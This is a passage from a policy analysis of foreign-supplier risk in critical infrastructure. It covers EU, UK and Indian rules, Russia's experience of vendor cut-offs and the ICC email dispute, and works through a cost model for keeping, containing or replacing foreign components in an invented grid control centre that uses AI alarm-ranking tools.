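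The standard is also voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. ETSI did not write it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it does not by itself create a legal presumption that a product complies with the Act.

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons debated its principles in January 2026. The bill would let regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if an incident in its systems could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or society. Much of the bill needs further regulations to take effect. Until then, the main rules for energy companies are still the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018.

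This test considers a supplier's importance, not its nationality. A British company that ran the alarm systems of ten utilities could qualify, while the Chinese maker of one replaceable board probably would not. The test is a sensible way to reduce accidental failures and attacks through a supplier, but it leaves hostile governments to other laws. Britain has used such laws to order telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

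### India: bills of materials for almost everything

India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, issued guidelines on software bills of materials in October 2024 and expanded them in July 2025 to cover bills of materials for hardware, AI and cryptography. The second version is meant for government bodies, the public sector, essential services and software exporters, and it encourages buyers to ask for these lists when they purchase software.

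CERT-In's SBOM has 21 fields, some of which are more practical than those in the American minimum, such as a component's known vulnerabilities, its patch status and the date when support ends. The origin field records whether a component is proprietary, open-source or from a third party, but not which country it comes from.

The cryptographic list looks especially timely after the warnings of December 2026. If a grid operator had already recorded which algorithms protect its updates and maintenance links, it could find the affected equipment within hours of learning which algorithms are weak.

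These are guidelines, so their effect depends on whether buyers and regulators insist on them. India is stricter about its grid. After a border clash with China in 2020, the power ministry ordered that imported grid equipment be tested for malware and trojans, and required permission for imports from certain countries, which were widely understood to include China.

### Paperwork and politics

Critics of duty-based rules fear that companies will write documents without improving security. The risk is real because the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both let many suppliers assess themselves, as the American attestations did before the US government made them optional. A vendor can describe in detail how it checks models even if those checks have never found a backdoor.

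EU authorities have more power to check products than their American counterparts had under that system. They can inspect a product, demand its documentation and order it off the market, and a supplier that submits false papers risks a fine. These powers should work fairly well against missing patches, default passwords and undeclared components, which an inspector can find, but much less well against deliberate sabotage.

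Critics of the plan for high-risk suppliers make the opposite complaint, that it has too little to do with engineering. China's foreign ministry said in January that the plan politicises cybersecurity and lacks a factual basis, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). China has an obvious interest in the outcome, but European lawyers also see a problem with the Commission's draft, which requires a supplier that wants an exemption to prove that its home government cannot interfere. No Chinese company can promise to disobey Chinese law, and the law firm CMS, in *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, expects the requirement to be difficult to meet.

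The heads of 17 European telecoms companies warned that removing high-risk equipment could use up the money for new 5G and 6G networks and interrupt service. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, covered the warning prominently. The draft would give mobile networks up to 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key assets. In other sectors, the Commission would have to consider the economic effects and the availability of alternatives before imposing a ban.

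Markéta Gregorová, who leads the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accepts part of the political objection. She wants the EU to exclude high-risk suppliers from critical systems, but on strict and objective criteria, according to the EESC's *Cybersecurity Act*, a record of an expert hearing. Tar (2026) reports in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* that she also wants member states to have a larger role in identifying those suppliers. This could improve the evidence, because national intelligence services know things the Commission doesn't, but it could also give China 27 governments to lobby.

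The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis thinks the governments have already conceded too much, and that refusing to name adversaries weakens the EU's influence. Risk assessments would also be worse if they ignored the supplier's home government. Kitson reports that officials will still weigh risks from non-EU countries when they assess each sector. If so, a supplier's Chinese origin will still count against it, but the supplier may find it harder to see how much, or to challenge the judgement in court.

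## Deciding whether to replace, contain or keep a foreign component

Most foreign components in critical facilities are legal, so their owners have to decide whether to replace them with domestic ones, contain them so that they can do less damage, or keep them as they are. The choice depends on how likely an attacker is to compromise the component, how likely the supplier is to disappear, and how much harm either event would cause.

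### What each option achieves

Only replacing a component removes a foreign government's power over it, and this works only if the new product is actually domestic and not just labelled that way. Pokrovsky's levels are meant to measure how domestic a product is.

Replacing a component costs more than the purchase price of the new one. US officials now have powers over installed grid equipment, and the law firm Pillsbury advises power companies to settle in their contracts who would pay for outages, spares, testing, restarting and renewed warranties if they had to replace something. The new product may also be immature. Russia's alternative to Microsoft Office took nearly a decade and about $100 million to create, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Russian industry faces code crisis as critical software pulled*. A grid control product may have only a few dozen potential users to fund its development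 and report faults, compared with millions for an office program.

Containment leaves the component in place and limits what it can reach, for example through network isolation or the fixed alarm classes in the invented control centre. It costs less than replacement and works whatever the supplier's nationality. But it does not secure supply, because an accelerator card behind a one-way gateway still wears out and needs a replacement.

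Keeping the component saves money but leaves both risks in place. This is reasonable when failure would do little harm or the supplier's government has little reason to interfere. Official British advice from 2022, published in ACCA's *Use of Russian technology products and services*, repeated an earlier warning that looking at a supplier's nationality is not normally enough. But after the invasion of Ukraine, it told certain organisations, including those providing services related to critical national infrastructure, to reconsider their Russian products. An owner who keeps a component should therefore set a date to review the decision, and review it sooner if relations with the supplier's country get worse.

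### The withdrawal of Western suppliers from Russia

Russia's experience since 2022 is the best evidence of the effects of a large supplier cut-off. Computer Weekly reported that SAP and Oracle announced on 3 March, a week after the invasion, that they would leave the country, and that Microsoft took similar steps. The American security company Netscout stopped sales, support and services. According to The Kyiv Independent's *American IT giants Netscout, Autodesk suspend operations in Russia* (2022), this left many Russian companies open to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it fails.

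Most installed software kept running while vendors withdrew in stages, starting with new sales. SAP and Microsoft were due to stop updates and services that August. In 2023 Microsoft told Russian companies that it would not extend their licences, according to The Record's *Microsoft to freeze license extensions for Russian companies*. By then customers had had about a year to switch, yet Forbes Russia estimated that up to 90 percent of corporate clients still used Microsoft products.

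The Record also reported warnings that missing updates would make Russian services easier to attack and that the lack of alternatives would push companies towards pirated software. A pirated copy may have been tampered with, so losing access to a foreign supplier can create a risk of sabotage that the original product did not have.

Pokrovsky writes that when foreign vendors refused support in 2022, Russian customers found they could not fully ensure reliability or security without access to a product's developers. He represents companies that want to sell replacements, but others described the same problem at the time. The chief information officer of the steelmaker Severstal said that equipment makers often do not give clients the code that runs their plants, according to The Star's *Russian industry faces code crisis as critical software pulled* (2022). Without that code, a factory cannot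 repair the software even if it has good programmers.

Many of the people who might have written replacements had also left Russia. DFRLab estimates that around 100,000 or more technologists had left by December 2022.

Nokia and Ericsson supplied as much as half of Russia's wireless network equipment. Sanctions barred them from delivering more, but they could still service what they had installed. An expert quoted in The Moscow Times' *Failing technology museum* (2022) said vendors were doing this for free because they could not charge Russian operators, and that it could not last. Russia's phone networks and power grid kept running under the sanctions.

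Even Russian-designed processors depended on foreign licences. Urusov explains in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (2023) that Baikal Electronics built its chips on designs licensed from the British company Arm. After Britain sanctioned Baikal in May 2022, the company could keep its existing licences but could not get new ones for its next generation of chips. Switching factories would not have solved the problem quickly either, because Urusov writes that moving a chip designed for TSMC to another manufacturer is only marginally easier than developing a new one.

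A facility's own government can also cause a cut-off. From 29 September 2024, the United States banned sales and updates of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Kaspersky replaced its program on American customers' computers with another company's product, UltraAV, according to ISC2's *Implications When a Cybersecurity Vendor Exits a Market* (2024), so the customers still had protection, but from a program they had not chosen.

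### The dispute over the International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reports that Microsoft did not respond to the news agency's request for comment.

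Microsoft (2025) gave a different account two weeks later. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists.

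Both versions can be true, since Khan could lose his account while everyone else at the court kept theirs. It is still unclear who decided to disconnect him. Microsoft told a British parliamentary committee that the court did. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in its statements and asked for a correction, although it still maintains that the court decides which users have access.

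Whether Microsoft or the court made the decision matters less for someone planning a critical facility than for Microsoft's reputation. In either case, an official in the Netherlands lost a working tool because of an order from Washington, and the provider had to obey Washington. If the court made the decision, it probably did so to protect the rest of its service.

The court then prepared for further American sanctions. By September 2026 it had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It had also paid staff months in advance. But choosing a local supplier did not end the court's exposure to sanctions. CNews reported in the same month that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the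 court because it feared American sanctions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies and gave the companies six months to end their business with it. But on the same day the US Treasury issued a licence for telecommunications and enterprise software (OFAC, *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office*, 2026). The licence also covers cloud services, according to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). American companies may therefore still supply these services to the court, but only while the US government allows it.

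The EU has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies from complying with the American measures. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". The statute might have given ProcoliX a legal reason to stay, but a company that also needs American customers or banks would then have to violate either the statute or the American measures.

### Preparing for a supplier cut-off

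Keeping spares is the simplest remedy for hardware, and an owner can calculate how many to buy. If each of the invented centre's eight accelerator cards has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, the centre should expect two failures over five years. If cards fail independently, two spares have about a 68 percent chance of being enough, and four have about a 95 percent chance. The centre should test the spares when they arrive, because it may not be able to return a faulty card later.

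Several facilities with the same equipment could share a stock of spare parts. In 2022, BNN Bloomberg reported a proposal in Russia for a common database of spare components that companies could share. Sharing saves money when parts fail at random, but it works less well if one flaw damages cards at every facility in the same week.

In source-code escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or the end of support. A critical facility should add sanctions and export bans to the agreed events. It should also choose an escrow company outside the supplier's home country, since a ban could stop a company there from releasing the code.

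The deposited code is of little use unless someone can build a working program from it. The contract should cover the build tools, the instructions and a way to sign new versions, and engineers should try a full build once a year. As Severstal's experience suggests, many equipment makers will refuse, and a buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The invented centre could probably get its domestic vendor's code but not the American designer's closed firmware.

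A second supplier helps only if no single government can stop both suppliers from delivering. The ProcoliX case shows how far a government's power to block suppliers can extend, and Russia has had a similar problem with Chinese companies. DGAP's *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (2023) expected China to expand in the Russian market only where there was no risk of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on companies in third countries that deal with a sanctioned customer. The owner also needs to test the second product in advance, because a supplier that is only named in a plan may need a year to deliver something that works.

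The owner can replace a foreign-controlled AI model with an open-weight copy on its machines, but the copy still needs containment in case it has a hidden trigger. The owner needs to store everything required to run the copy, including drivers, libraries and settings, and check that it starts on a machine with no internet connection. A facility that prefers a stronger online model can keep a smaller local one as a fallback and replay old alarms through both every few months. If the fallback handles the critical alarms correctly, the facility can tolerate losing the online account.

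### A worked decision for the invented control centre

The invented centre can compare its options with a simple formula. All the figures here are invented and in millions of dollars over five years:

Cost = C + 5(pL + qS)

C is the cost of the option itself. The yearly chance that someone compromises the system and does serious harm is p, and L is the loss if that happens, here 200. The yearly chance of a supplier cut-off is q, and S is the resulting loss, here 60, mostly from emergency purchases and months of manual work.

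If the centre keeps the system as it is, C is 0 and p is 2 percent. Over five years, that risk has an expected cost of 5 × 0.02 × 200 = 20, and the cut-off risk adds 5 × q × 60 = 300q.

Containment costs 3 for the gateways, the duplicate server and the staff time. It lowers p to 0.6 percent, so the total is 3 + 6 + 300q, or 9 + 300q. The 300q term is unchanged because containment does not secure supply.

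Replacement costs 12. It lowers p only to 1.5 percent, because the new product is less well tested and a foreign state can still break into a domestic supplier. The total is 12 + 15 = 27 if replacement removes the cut-off risk entirely, which is a generous assumption for an AI server.

| Yearly chance of cut-off (q) | Keep | Contain | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 12 | 27 |
| 3% | 29 | 18 | 27 |
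| 6% | 38 | 27 | 27 |
| 10% | 50 | 39 | 27 |

Containment is cheapest while the chance of a cut-off, q, is below 6 percent a year, or about 27 percent over five years. Above that, replacement is cheapest. With these figures, keeping the system unchanged never makes sense, because containment costs 11 less whatever the value of q.

The remedies for a cut-off change this result considerably. If the centre spends 2 more on spares, stored software and a tested fallback, and this reduces S from 60 to 20, containment totals 11 + 100q. Replacement is then cheaper only if q exceeds 16 percent. The extra spending pays for itself once q is above 1 percent.

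### How much depends on p

The values of p are the weakest part of the calculation, so the centre should see what happens when they change.

| Change from the original figures | Cheapest option at low q | Replacement wins when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Contain | 6% |
| Every p is a tenth as large | Keep | 3.8% |
| Containment works half as well (p = 1.3%) | Contain | 3.7% |
| The domestic product is mature (p = 0.5%) | Contain | 2.7% |
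| The domestic product is poor (p = 3%) | Contain | 11% |

The second row matters most for facilities that buy from close allies. In this example, containment costs more than the harm it prevents if the original risk is below about 0.43 percent a year. The last two rows show that the quality of the domestic product can matter as much as the politics, so an owner should test the replacement before comparing prices.

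Nobody can measure the probabilities of compromise well. Card failures are common and have physical causes, so a maker can count them. Serious compromises of AI systems in control rooms are rare, victims often keep them secret, and some go unnoticed. Even if each of 100 similar centres had a 0.6 percent risk of compromise a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none would be compromised in five years. A clean record is also a weak guide to next year, because an attacker can change its plans after an election or a border clash.

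The chance of a cut-off is slightly easier to judge because governments announce sanctions and export rules. Even so, few people in 2021 would have thought it likely that Russian companies would be cut off a year later.

An owner can still use the formula by working backwards to the value of q at which the decision changes. People who cannot say whether q is 2 or 4 percent may agree that it is below 6. It helps to have several people, including someone from outside the purchasing department, write down their estimates separately, and then to calculate the result for the highest and lowest. If containment is the better option in both cases, the owner can choose it without a more exact estimate.

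### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one facility, but a government that requires domestic products decides for all of them. Suppose ten grid centres each have a 1.5 percent yearly risk of compromise. If they use unrelated products, the chance that attackers compromise all ten in the same year is practically zero. If they all use the same domestic product and one flaw lets attackers into every copy, that chance is 1.5 percent. The average number of compromised centres is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw does more harm because neighbouring grids normally help each other after a failure, and none could if all ten were compromised.

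Ukraine suffered an attack of this kind in June 2017 through a domestic product, the accounting program M.E.Doc, which many companies there used to file their taxes. Its popularity in Ukraine made it a good way to attack the country. Hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the program's maker and used its updates to spread NotPetya, malware that destroyed data. NotPetya disrupted banks, ministries and transport within hours and then spread abroad. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

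Dependence on one product is risky whatever its origin, because a single fault can disable many facilities at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed with a popular foreign product. A rule requiring domestic products can increase this risk if only one local company qualifies. A government can reduce it by approving at least two products that share little code. Facilities should also limit what domestic products can access and install their updates in stages.

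The formula also omits loss of capability. A domestic accelerator may be slower, and a domestic model may rank more alarms in the wrong order. If the resulting longer outages cost the invented centre 1 million a year, the cost of replacement rises from 27 million to 32 million, and containment stays cheaper until q reaches about 7.7 percent. Waiting for a good domestic product also does harm if it leaves the centre without a useful tool.

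The formula's most serious omission may be that a crisis between two states makes both a cut-off and an attack more likely, so the two are likely to happen together. The formula adds the two losses as if they were unrelated. Netscout's Russian customers lost protection against denial-of-service attacks in March 2022, while pro-Ukrainian volunteers were carrying out such attacks on Russian websites.

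Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a serious crisis with the supplier's home state, and that in a crisis the chance of a cut-off is 80 percent and the chance of an attack is 20 percent. The chance of both in the same year is then 0.32 percent. If the centre treated them as independent, with p at 0.6 percent and q at 3 percent, it would estimate only 0.018 percent. An attack during a cut-off could also do more damage than the sum of the two losses, because there would be no one to supply a patch or a new card. If the combined loss were 500 instead of 260, containment would cost nearly 4 more over the five years. With q at 3 percent, its total would rise from 18 to about 22, which is still below 27, but by about 5 instead of 9.

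### Where to spend a limited budget

Suppose the invented centre has 5 million to spend over five years, which is enough for containment and preparation but not for replacement. It should start with measures that help against several harms at once:

1. Rehearse running the control room without the AI tool. This costs little more than staff time and reduces the loss from sabotage, a cut-off or an ordinary breakdown.
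2. Close or restrict outside connections, starting with remote maintenance and any undocumented modem.
3. Store verified offline copies of the software, firmware, drivers and model, and get a licence that works without contacting the supplier.
4. Buy four spare cards and a spare server board.
5. Use the next contract renewal to ask for source-code escrow, notice of any change of owner or subcontractor, and the right to substitute another product. Pillsbury gives similar advice on notice and substitution to American power companies.
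6. Test a second model and a second hardware supplier.
7. Replace foreign components as they wear out, beginning with those that someone abroad can still change or switch off.

A component that can operate breakers and stops working without its foreign supplier's servers should be replaced first. The centre can't contain it without disabling it, and spare parts would not help. A government order to remove a component also takes precedence, though the owner may be able to negotiate the timing.

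For most other components, replacement is much cheaper if the centre waits until they wear out. If it would have to spend 7 on a new foreign server anyway, choosing a domestic one at 12 adds only 5. The comparable cost of replacement then falls from 27 to 20, and replacement beats plain containment once q exceeds about 3.7 percent. In the years before the current server wears out, the centre can test domestic products on its old alarms to find out whether any is good enough.
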